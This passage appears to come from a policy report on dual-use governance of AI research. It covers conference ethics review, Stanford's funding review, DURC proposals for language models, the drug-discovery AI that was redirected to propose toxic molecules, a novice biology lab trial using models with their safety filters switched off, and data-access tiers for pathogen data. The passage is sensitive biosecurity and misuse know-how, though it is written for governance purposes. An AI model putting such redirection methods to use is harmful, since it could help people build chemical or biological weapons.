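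Conferences had a similar gap. In 2019 the language-processing conference EMNLP published a paper on software that predicted prison terms from Chinese court records. Leins and colleagues used it as a test case. The data omitted defendants' first names but kept their surnames, and the paper mentioned no ethical review. That year's call for papers gave reviewers no ethical standard to apply. Leins and colleagues wanted authors to document their data and assess the risks of releasing models, but they doubted that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional body, should act as an ethical gatekeeper or had the resources to do so.

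The harm from the prison software would come from courts using it as intended, so it was not really a dual-use problem. Many of the problems that conferences later reviewed also involved harm from intended use, or concerned privacy and consent. This helps explain why their review systems are better at finding badly sourced datasets than dangerous capabilities.

### Impact statements and checklists

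For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both good and bad. The organisers also reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, according to the call for papers quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*.

Authors had little guidance on writing broader impact statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) cites a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year. Respondents expressed "nonchalance" about the statement and considered it a burden, and a majority spent less than two hours on it.

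*AI Ethics Statements* (2021), an analysis of the statements from all the 2020 papers, found that authors tended to say more about benefits than harms. Privacy, fairness, robustness and safety came up often. These statements were a first attempt, and authors had few examples to follow, but anyone who wants a paper accepted also has a reason to stress its benefits. Grant applicants have the same incentive. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that public funders ask about the impact of research in terms such as "public benefit", which gives applicants little reason to describe risks.

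In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, to cover more aspects of responsible research and make them part of writing the paper (NeurIPS, 2021). In the checklist, NeurIPS asked authors to consider harms from misuse, whether intentional or not, and suggested remedies such as restricting access to a model or publishing defences along with attacks. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main language-processing conferences, gives authors much the same list.

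Two other leading machine learning conferences had similar rules in 2025. ICML required an impact statement but offered a stock sentence for authors who had nothing particular to report. ICLR asked authors to follow a code of ethics and made an ethics statement optional. An author who sees no danger can meet any of these requirements in a few minutes. McMillan and Abelson could have done so for the uranium paper they published in 1940.

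### Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS also brought in a pool of outside ethics reviewers. Ordinary reviewers could flag a paper over ethical concerns, and the organisers sent it to the pool if its technical reviews were strong. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat (*NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts of interest*) that such a paper would also need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers.

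The organisers' account of that year appears in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. The figures for the following years come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) and NeurIPS (2023).

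| Year | Papers flagged | Ethics reviewers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13, counting only those with strong technical reviews | 22 | 4 rejected on ethical grounds, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 265 of 9,122 in the main track | 105 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted after meeting conditions |
| 2022 | 419 in the main track, 81 on datasets | 128 | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditions for 4 dataset papers |
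| 2023 | 395 in the main track, 107 on datasets | 396 | No count of rejections |

The counts are rough. Luccioni and colleagues reported 500 flagged papers for 2022, but NeurIPS later gave the total as 474. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) dates the power to reject a paper on ethics alone to 2021, which conflicts with the four rejections in 2020. Still, outright rejection was clearly rare. Bengio and colleagues described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive".

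Ethics review depended heavily on which papers the ordinary reviewers flagged, and they were inconsistent. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees as an experiment. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of less than one paper, so the committees had some shared sense of what was worrying, but not much.

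The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. When two of them read the same paper in 2021, both found no ethical issue in about 35 per cent of cases, and they disagreed in about 26 per cent. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked how the results were presented. In 2022, more than 112 papers were flagged without explanation. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* describe the same problem at natural language processing conferences, where a "huge majority" of flags come without a justification.

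Reviewers also failed to flag some papers, which the NeurIPS organisers found in both 2021 and 2022 by searching the submissions for words connected with surveillance and biometric data. Keyword searches can catch a familiar problem, such as the use of a dataset that its makers have withdrawn, but would probably miss a new capability that has no established name.

Most of the issues that ethics reviewers examined had little to do with weapons or crime. In 2023 reviewers flagged 122 main-track papers over discrimination and fairness, 91 over privacy and security, and 76 over inappropriate applications or impact. *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (NAACL, 2021) describes seven conditional acceptances, most of which concerned how authors had handled research on people. Reviewers also raised concerns about misuse, and Bengio and colleagues list examples such as software that could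 generate convincing misinformation and papers describing attacks on working systems whose owners had not been warned. A reviewer can tell authors to warn a system's owner, but for text generators reviewers mostly asked authors to add a discussion.

By 2026 the rules on misuse were more explicit. In its handbook for authors, NeurIPS (2026) refuses "research whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems" and asks authors to add safeguards when they release models with a high risk of misuse, for example by making users accept a code of conduct. The ban is narrow, since a method for tracking vehicles from the air could be used in a missile without that being its primary goal. A code of conduct also does little to stop users who are willing to lie when they accept it.

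Ethics reviewers now only advise. According to NeurIPS (2026), the ordinary programme committee decides which papers to accept and may reject one that grossly violates the conference's code of ethics. In past cases, the organisers gave authors detailed guidance and invited them to resubmit. Chen and Hyland (2025), who chaired the 2025 ethics review, promised not to label flagged papers publicly and let authors of accepted papers decide whether to publish their ethics reviews. Confidentiality protects authors from mass public criticism over an unfounded flag, but it makes the system hard for outsiders to evaluate. The university committees that reviewed dual-use research of concern (DURC) had the same problem.

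### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Bernstein and colleagues wanted researchers to consider harms before they had chosen their data and methods. At Stanford they persuaded an AI institute that funds research across the university to withhold grant money until applicants had completed a review. It works in five steps:

1. Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal. They name the main risks to society, give principles for reducing them, and explain how the project's design follows those principles.
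2. The institute judges the proposals on merit and passes on those it wants to fund.
3. A panel of academics reads the proposals and statements. One panel included members from computer science, medicine, philosophy, history and sociology.
4. The panel accepts the plan or asks for changes, and may suggest collaborators or raise risks that the applicants missed.
5. The panel makes its recommendation, and the institute decides whether to release the money.

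Suppose a team wants to build software that helps students stay in education. The software might learn to focus on the students who are easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to leave. The team could recruit a colleague who studies marginalised students and test whether the software works equally well for different groups. These changes are easy to make at the proposal stage, but much harder once the team has collected its data and trained a model.

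In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the applicants at least once on all the large grants and on 29 per cent of the small ones. The problems it raised most often included dual use, harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data and failure to involve people the project would affect. In surveys and interviews afterwards, 58 per cent of researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

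The researchers reported changing their plans, which is better evidence of an effect than a count of flagged papers. However, Bernstein and colleagues did not measure whether the changes made the projects safer, and people who may apply for more grants have a reason to speak well of the process. Researchers with other funding could also avoid the panel.

### What researchers do without a board

Most researchers have no such panel. For *Thorny Roses* (2023), Kaffee, Arora and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, between April and June 2022. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 77 per cent considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. Nearly a third did nothing to prevent misuse. The most common precaution, mentioned by 22.7 per cent,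 was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5 per cent felt positive about their institutions' support.

Another 208 people started the survey but did not finish it. Those who finished were probably more interested in misuse than their colleagues, so the true share of researchers who take no precautions may be higher. One respondent wrote "Please don't ruin science" in objection to the whole enterprise.

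Kaffee and colleagues responded with a checklist of eight questions for authors. Four concern whether anyone could use the work for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation. The others cover intended uses, precautions, ethics training and approval by an ethics board. The group argued that existing checklists did not cover dual use, although the NeurIPS checklist had mentioned intentional misuse since 2021. Their version is more specific, but almost any translation program would require a yes to the question about military use. The checklist would be more useful if it asked how much the work adds to what a military or a criminal can already do.

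### Applying DURC to language models

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) proposed classifying research on powerful generative AI, including language models, as dual use research of concern (DURC). They thought biology was a closer comparison than nuclear physics because language models, like microbes, require no scarce material such as uranium, and individuals and small laboratories can work with them.

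They wrote a digital version of each of the seven categories of experiment used by NSABB, the American government's biosecurity advisers. The table lists five of them in shortened form, each with an ordinary project that would also fit the digital version.

| NSABB's category | Grinbaum and Adomaitis's digital version | Ordinary research that also fits |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an agent or toxin more harmful | Models can produce persuasive disinformation and deepfakes or improve cyberattacks | Making a model write more clearly |
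| Disrupts immunity or a vaccine's effect | Models have outpaced watermarks, fact-checking and moderation | Making generated text sound more natural |
| Changes which hosts an agent can infect | Falling costs let more people misuse models | Making a model cheaper to train |
| Makes a population more susceptible | People and professions come to depend on models | Extending a model to another language |
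| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Models can develop new abilities that lead to new kinds of harm | Training a larger model |

The digital categories cover nearly all research on language models, as the examples show. NSABB's categories describe what a particular experiment would do to a particular organism or toxin, so most biology falls outside them, whereas Grinbaum and Adomaitis's categories mostly describe what language models in general can do. American policy also narrowed NSABB's categories with a list of agents, and the digital categories have no such list.

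A category this broad would give any committee more work than it could handle. NeurIPS alone received 13,321 submissions in 2023. If one in ten had counted as DURC, the conference would have needed more than 1,300 reviews, whereas HHS completed three in about five years.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis may not have minded that the label was so broad. They did not want to prohibit the research, and they thought the label had symbolic and political value because it would show that governments took language models seriously. That is a reasonable aim, but the label doesn't help a committee decide which of two proposals to examine more closely.

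They recommended that developers test models for abuse, publish the results, use better training data and mark machine-written text so that software can recognise it. They also wanted clear rules on how developers, users and others share responsibility, and warned against filtering so heavily that models produce bland language. Most of this applies to models that already exist. They borrowed biology's categories but not its main procedure, which is to review a project before it begins.

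A committee could review narrower categories of projects, such as those intended to make a model better at breaking into computers without human help or to remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download. Both are specific changes that researchers can measure. These categories would still miss some cases, because a model can gain a dangerous skill from general training that wasn't designed to produce it. A duty to stop and report unexpected results, like the one in the 2026 American policy on biology, would partly address this gap.

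### How the schemes compare with biology's

| Scheme | When review happens | Power to refuse | Who judges | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American biology rules | Before funding and during the project | The government can refuse or withdraw money | Researchers, university committees, funders and, since 2026, an independent body | Mostly outside unless they take federal money |
| NeurIPS ethics review | After the research, before the conference accepts the paper | Programme chairs can reject the paper | Volunteers from several disciplines advise | Covered only when they submit papers |
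| Stanford's review | After the merit review, before the grant | The institute can withhold its money | Academics from several departments advise | Outside |
| Kaffee and colleagues' checklist | While planning and before publishing | None | Authors | Covered if they choose to use it |

Stanford's review most resembles biology's in its timing and in making funding conditional on review. It covers a broader range of harms than biology's, including unfairness and unrepresentative data, but far fewer projects. NeurIPS reviews thousands of papers from universities and companies, but only after the research is done, when it can do little to change it.

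The schemes also differ in their reviewers' expertise. Of the 105 people NeurIPS recruited in 2021, 92 had expertise in discrimination and fairness and 34 in privacy and security. That suits the issues reviewers usually flag. But NeurIPS also expects its ethics reviewers to judge the risk from autonomous weapons, and a background in fairness does little to prepare them for that. These volunteers, who each have two weeks to read a few papers, have neither the knowledge nor the secret information that the NSA brought to cryptography papers.

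### Objections and replies

Biologists took decades to develop a list of worrying experiments, and machine learning researchers have not agreed on one. Any list might soon be out of date. Kaffee and colleagues cite Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope, who argued in 2009 that legislators cannot write precise bans for a fast-changing science or predict which results will prove harmful. Marchant and Pope preferred to outlaw misuse, but such laws work best when the police can find the culprit and the damage is bearable, and they do little about a foreign government. A short list that experts revise every year would probably be more useful than waiting for agreement. It would need clearer language than biology's guidance, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis criticize for asking scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible".

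Review at a conference comes too late to change much of the work. Reviewing proposals avoids this, but the danger may not be apparent from a proposal, as with the one that led to RSA. Kaffee and colleagues also note that people can often identify harms more clearly once they have a finished program. A sensible approach is to review work briefly at the start, and again before release if the results are surprising. The laboratory or its funder should do the second review, because they can still act before the work becomes public.

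Preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review, are a harder problem for conferences. NeurIPS allows them, so a dangerous method may be public for months before an ethics reviewer reads about it. Rejecting the paper would then punish its authors without removing the method. A conference can still ask authors to withhold a model or dataset they have not yet released. It could also refuse papers whose authors skipped an earlier review, as medical journals do with experiments on patients that lacked ethical approval. Laboratories would then need somewhere to submit their work for that earlier review.

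The largest gap in ethics review is at companies. Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that the DURC framework depends on government grants, while the main developers of generative AI rely on private money. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could require review before assigning staff or interns to a project, as Stanford does before releasing grant money. Microsoft Research has run an ethics review programme since 2013. Internal reviews can start early and draw on people who understand the technology, but the company can overrule them. Outsiders cannot make it follow a review's findings without a law or a customer powerful enough to insist.

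Review also has drawbacks. Grinbaum and Adomaitis worry that researchers without an established reputation would struggle to comply, and that restrictions would keep models and data from people who want to check published results. A doctoral student has to fill in the forms herself, without the compliance staff a large company can hire. The burden would be lighter if most projects needed only a page and a quick answer, as most of the small grants at Stanford did, but no committee could work that quickly if the categories were broad.

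### Reviewing access instead of publication

Some of these difficulties shrink if the reviewer examines who gets to use a model instead of who may publish a paper. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a virus evade immunity could ask it in identical words, so software that reads only the question cannot tell them apart.

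Wybitul proposes that companies check the user as well. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof of identity or training each requires. In the example, basic biology stays open, gene-editing instructions require an identity check, and detailed questions about viral surfaces require a biosafety certificate. When the model starts to produce restricted material, the system looks up the user's credentials and answers, asks for proof or refuses. In doubtful cases it could answer but keep a record for later inspection.

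Credential checks would make it harder to split a forbidden request into several innocent-looking ones, because each piece might require a credential. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required proof for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries to a general-purpose model. But that is an average over all users. A virologist would face the checks routinely, and one in a country without a recognised certificate might not be able to pass them.

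Wybitul did not build or test the system. Credentials also can't show a person's intent, so an insider like the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would pass every check. Linking names to questions would also create a record that could expose people if it leaked.

Access control does cover companies, which operate the most capable models, and a company can tighten it after release if it finds a new danger. It works only while the company keeps the weights on its own computers. Once anyone can download a model, nobody checks the user's certificate. A training method described in a paper is available to every reader from the start.

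## AI models for chemistry and biology, 2022–2026

Some machine learning models for chemistry and biology could help people make the older weapons, so the connection is more than an analogy. Design tools learn from molecules or genetic sequences, then propose new ones or predict how they will behave. Most of their users already know the science. General language models answer questions in ordinary words, so they might also help people who don't. Most of the controls that researchers have borrowed from biology were meant for design tools, and some would do little to prevent misuse of a language model.

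### The toxic-molecule demonstration

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company had worked on toxicity for years, but its scientists and their co-authors later wrote that the thought of such misuse "had never previously struck us", in a passage quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

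The researchers Sean Ekins and Fabio Urbina set software that normally avoids toxic molecules to search for them instead. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, it proposed about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the software predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent.

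Urbina and his colleagues showed that a company could quickly and cheaply turn a drug-discovery tool to harmful ends, but they did not show that the new molecules were poisonous, because they made and tested none of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, draws the same distinction and points out that the hazard is how easily the team redirected the tool. The team deliberately stopped before narrowing down the list of molecules, and did not work out whether a chemist could make them, where the ingredients would come from, or how anyone would deliver the result.

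Outside experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, told Scientific American that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. Aum Shinrikyo's history supports both points, since the cult struggled to make and spread a known poison. A new molecule would be more useful to a state with its own chemists, or to someone trying to avoid the lists of chemicals that sellers and inspectors watch. The Chemical Weapons Convention would still ban it as a weapon.

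Manufacturing is the more practical worry. Urbina and his colleagues noted that many companies make molecules to order with few checks on whether a new one is extremely toxic. More checks would help, whether the customer designed the molecule with software or found it in a library.

### Deciding what to publish

The demonstration also led to an unusual case of prepublication review in machine learning. The team left out details of its method, although the journal's reviewers could see them. In slides for a later talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins records that the Swiss government laboratory behind the conference approved the paper before submission. The editor and reviewers then cut more details. The process took five months, and the paper came out by accident before anyone had told the team.

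It helped this review that everyone involved already knew the subject was dangerous. An arms-control laboratory had commissioned the talk and could supply expertise that an ordinary machine learning conference lacks. The same company's earlier papers on predicting toxicity had prompted no such discussion, though they described part of what made the demonstration possible.

Urbina and his colleagues wanted companies that use AI for drug discovery to adopt a code of conduct inspired by the Hague Ethical Guidelines, train their employees and secure their software. They also asked universities to teach computing students about misuse, and suggested a hotline for reporting anyone designing toxic molecules without a medical purpose. A code might have made Ekins and Urbina think about misuse sooner, but it would have helped less with their decision about publishing, because the Hague guidelines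 offer little advice on that.

Ekins later asked of the publication, "should it have even happened?" He recommended weighing the benefits and risks of such work, and planning how to share the results, before starting it. He said the paper drew attention from the White House, the FBI and the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials. The case is a small counterexample to Zunger's theory of how scientists learn restraint, because this company learned from an invitation to give a talk.

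### A laboratory trial with novices

A design tool is of limited use to someone who can't work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models could make up for that lack of skill. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was a type used in gene therapy, not a dangerous pathogen.

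Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models. The staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

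The main test was whether a participant completed three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five with only the internet (6.6 per cent). Two more successes would have put the language-model group ahead. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

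Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them, far higher than the trial produced. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it does not prove that language models do not help.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Of the participants with language models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight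 than the planned one.

Language models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that novices were poorly equipped to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits the idea that much laboratory skill is tacit and easier to learn by watching than by reading. But more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, so this skill was less of an obstacle than the researchers had expected.

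The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. On the other hand, they had only four hours a day, could not study at home, and had received four hours of training in using language models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

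AI companies had a stake in the study's outcome, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading developers, helped fund it. The Forum and the other funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that weighed the risks of publication and authorised it. The funders did not control the study's design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance, which makes it less likely that anyone adjusted the result to suit the funders.

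### What developers say about newer models

Developers had started taking precautions before the trial began. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Participants in the trial could use that model, but their results do not show that the precaution was unnecessary, because safeguards have to account for unusually capable users as well as average ones.

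In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, with its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In it, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that it could give them substantial extra help. It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

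These findings are consistent with the trial. Hong and colleagues measured how much mid-2025 models helped beginners on average, while Anthropic was assessing a 2026 model used by people with money and expertise. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which many of the trial's participants could not do. A well-resourced group might therefore gain much more from the same model than beginners would.

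Anthropic's judgement is harder to check than the trial. Outsiders cannot repeat most of a developer's tests, and the company bears the burden if it decides that a model has crossed a threshold. It also has some reason to make its models sound powerful. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so it is now uncertain how much the models help novices. Newer models do much better on written tests, but the trial suggests that high scores may not lead to success in the laboratory.

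### Leaving dangerous data out

If a model never sees data on dangerous pathogens, it may be less able to help design one. For this reason, the developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, left out viral proteins from its training data, and the developers of Evo 2, which works with DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) reports that both models did worse on tests involving the missing viruses.

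That is good evidence that the data matter, but weaker evidence that leaving them out will keep a model safe. Some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting related sequences that were not in the added training data, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Anyone can download Evo 2, and many viral sequences are public, so a skilled user could undo at least part of the omission.

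Leaving sensitive data out of training seems to work less well in chemistry. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, found that models trained without any examples from a sensitive region could still make predictions about it by extrapolating from the remaining data. Urbina's team had seen something similar when its software proposed known nerve agents that were not in its training data.

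Campbell and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive examples but adding random errors to them, so that a model trained on the data predicts poorly for similar molecules. They tested the method on artificial data and a real dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in fat, but not on data about poisons, and they tried only a few types of model. The method could harm patients if the errors also affect predictions for molecules that matter in medicine, because chemists use toxicity predictions to avoid making dangerous drugs by accident.

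General language models learn about biology from papers, textbooks and websites, so developers who want to keep dangerous knowledge out of them have to filter text. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which filtering did this without damaging the models' general abilities. The filtered models were also harder to retrain for harm than models with safeguards added after training, but they could still use a dangerous document if a user supplied it. Filtering should therefore hinder a novice more than someone who already knows what to look for. It would be most useful for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor how people use them.

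### Biosecurity Data Levels

Each developer chooses whether to leave data out. Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the most dangerous data before developers can get them. Their proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would apply to newly created data. The name comes from the safety levels of biological laboratories, but the two sets of levels do not correspond.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use them |
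|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users of a managed service that keeps records |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or avoid detection | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | What makes viruses that could infect people spread, cause illness or resist treatment | Users with approval for the particular use |
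| 4 | What would make potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Users who have passed screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in what Bloomfield and colleagues call a trusted research environment. They would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and could take away only results that someone had checked. Researchers in England already analyse patient records this way. Training a large AI model there would be much harder, because the secure site would need a lot of computing power and would have to prevent the data from leaving in the model's weights.

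In their proposal, Bloomfield and colleagues try to correct familiar faults in the DURC rules, such as the vague test of what scientists can "reasonably" anticipate and the incomplete coverage of private research. They also think the rules leave too much to funders and universities. They propose an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write clear definitions and bind everyone, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. Governments would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

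However, their draft repeats one of the faults. It defines each restricted level by what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system, and leaves the board to make this standard more objective. They acknowledge that the levels are hypotheses. The scheme puts most weight on experiments that measure what a virus does, but some models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If that approach keeps improving, level 1 data could become as dangerous as level 3 data.

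The experiments with ESM3 and Evo 2 support the general idea, but nobody has tested whether these five levels would reduce misuse. The scheme would have limited effect on general language models, which can already explain published virology, though it would matter more if developers trained them on laboratory data or connected them to specialised design tools. Dangerous biological data are expensive to produce and come from relatively few laboratories, so a regulator would have fewer places to watch than with most computing controls.

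### Access to design tools

Developers can also control who uses a finished tool. Urbina's team suggested waiting lists, credential checks, and online services that limit how many molecules a user can generate. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation would be premature until someone had shown that such tools made weapons easier to build. Her objection is stronger against a law than against a company checking its customers, because company checks cost less and are easier to reverse.

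Speakers at the National Academies workshop in 2025 disagreed about whether graded access would work in practice. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a data repository whose staff check every submission, thought the technology was fairly easy but deciding who should run the system was hard. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore was more doubtful, saying that a design system is difficult to share in parts and that "once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control". Some participants suggested starting with a small group of users and widening access as evidence on the risks came in, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

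Brase's objection is right about files that people can download, but an online service lets its owner cut off a user. Running one would burden many academic biologists, who would have to pay for computers and staff long after their grants had ended. This control suits general language models better, because their largest developers already run them as services. But those developers have difficulty telling a vaccine researcher from an attacker among millions of customers, a problem Wybitul's credential checks are meant to solve. There is no good evidence on how many would-be attackers such checks would stop on either kind of service.

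### If-then rules

Some of these restrictions would be unnecessary if the dangers never arrived. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies found a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of AI-enabled biological tools. In a summary, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, the organisation stated that no available tool could design a novel virus and that no known dataset could train one to do it.

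The report therefore recommended an "if-then" approach. Officials would decide in advance which developments would change the level of risk, watch for them, and respond when one occurred. For example, if someone assembled a large dataset linking viral genes to how easily viruses spread, the government would reassess what models could do with it. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a University of Virginia blog post, contrasts this approach with blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks.

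In September 2025, researchers reported using genome models to design new viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses do not infect people, and a human pathogen would be much harder to design. But *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a June 2026 paper, notes that the work raised concern about applying similar methods to small viruses with pandemic potential. The paper argues for weighing risks and benefits before a model is finished. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* gives a reason for calm, which is that someone still has to make and test an AI-generated design to learn whether it has any practical value.

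An if-then rule needs a precisely defined condition. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) lists abilities to watch for, such as generating more transmissible variants of a pandemic pathogen. These resemble the DURC categories, but they describe what a model can do instead of what an experiment would do. They are also much narrower than the categories Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed for language models, so a committee could plausibly test for them.

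This if-then approach also applies well to general language models. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is a rule of the same kind, and developers can run tests before release. The main weakness is that testers may discover a dangerous ability only after the weights are public, when the response the rule requires can achieve little.

### Scoring preprints

Rules about new models and data would not affect what biologists have already published. To see how much of this published work might cause concern, Sharma and colleagues collected 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server. They searched the titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms, which left 2,361 papers. They then used GPT-4.1, a language model, to score the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, including nine based on American DURC policy.

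GPT-4.1 gave 232 of the 1,000 papers an average of at least 3 on one or more criteria, and 114 reached that level on a DURC criterion. The keyword search had already discarded more than 95 per cent of the biology preprints. If the other papers that passed the search resembled these 1,000, the method would flag about 1 per cent of the whole collection.

Even that figure is uncertain. No large group of human experts checked the scores. GPT-4.1's repeated scores did not reach the usual standard for reliable conclusions on any of the 17 criteria, and a second language model gave the same papers an average score about one-sixth as high. Sharma and colleagues also call one criterion "altered host range" in one place and "enhanced transmissibility" in another. The method did give scores close to zero to random papers from outside the filtered group, so it can at least separate ordinary research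 from research on dangerous pathogens.

A flag is weak evidence that a paper would help an attacker. One flagged abstract came from a study of how bat coronaviruses spread to other species, which is useful public-health research. Titles and abstracts also leave out most of the practical detail. The scores might help a biosafety committee or a preprint server decide which papers an expert should read first, but they are not good enough to justify withholding a paper. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press said at the National Academies workshop that bioRxiv already screens submissions for dangerous material but needs more resources and a better way to know what to worry about.

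Sharma and colleagues also see their method as a way to choose papers to exclude from a language model's training data. Mistakes would do less harm there than in publishing, since people could still read a paper flagged in error. The method would be harder to apply to machine learning papers because the search of bioRxiv relied on official lists of pathogens and techniques, and no government has an equivalent list for computing.

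## Nuclear comparisons in AI policy, 2023–2026

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues suggested that AI researchers learn from nuclear technology, mostly to help them decide what to publish. By 2023, people were using the same history to argue about who should build the most capable models. That May, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international inspectorate for advanced AI, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Others have since called for a government effort like the Manhattan Project, or for a shared international laboratory like the physics centre CERN.

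Most of these proposals concern treaties and inspectors more than research papers. They matter for research norms because both supporters and opponents rely on claims about whether secrecy worked in the 1940s. Controls on computer chips would also determine which researchers could run large experiments.

### Hatz's review

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and had to draw explicitly on the nuclear field. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in any depth, works that recommended nothing, and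 arguments for extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. She sorted the rest into four problem areas:

- Early development: how scientists and governments handled nuclear technology between the discovery of fission and the first plans for international control. The value of secrecy is a main dispute here.
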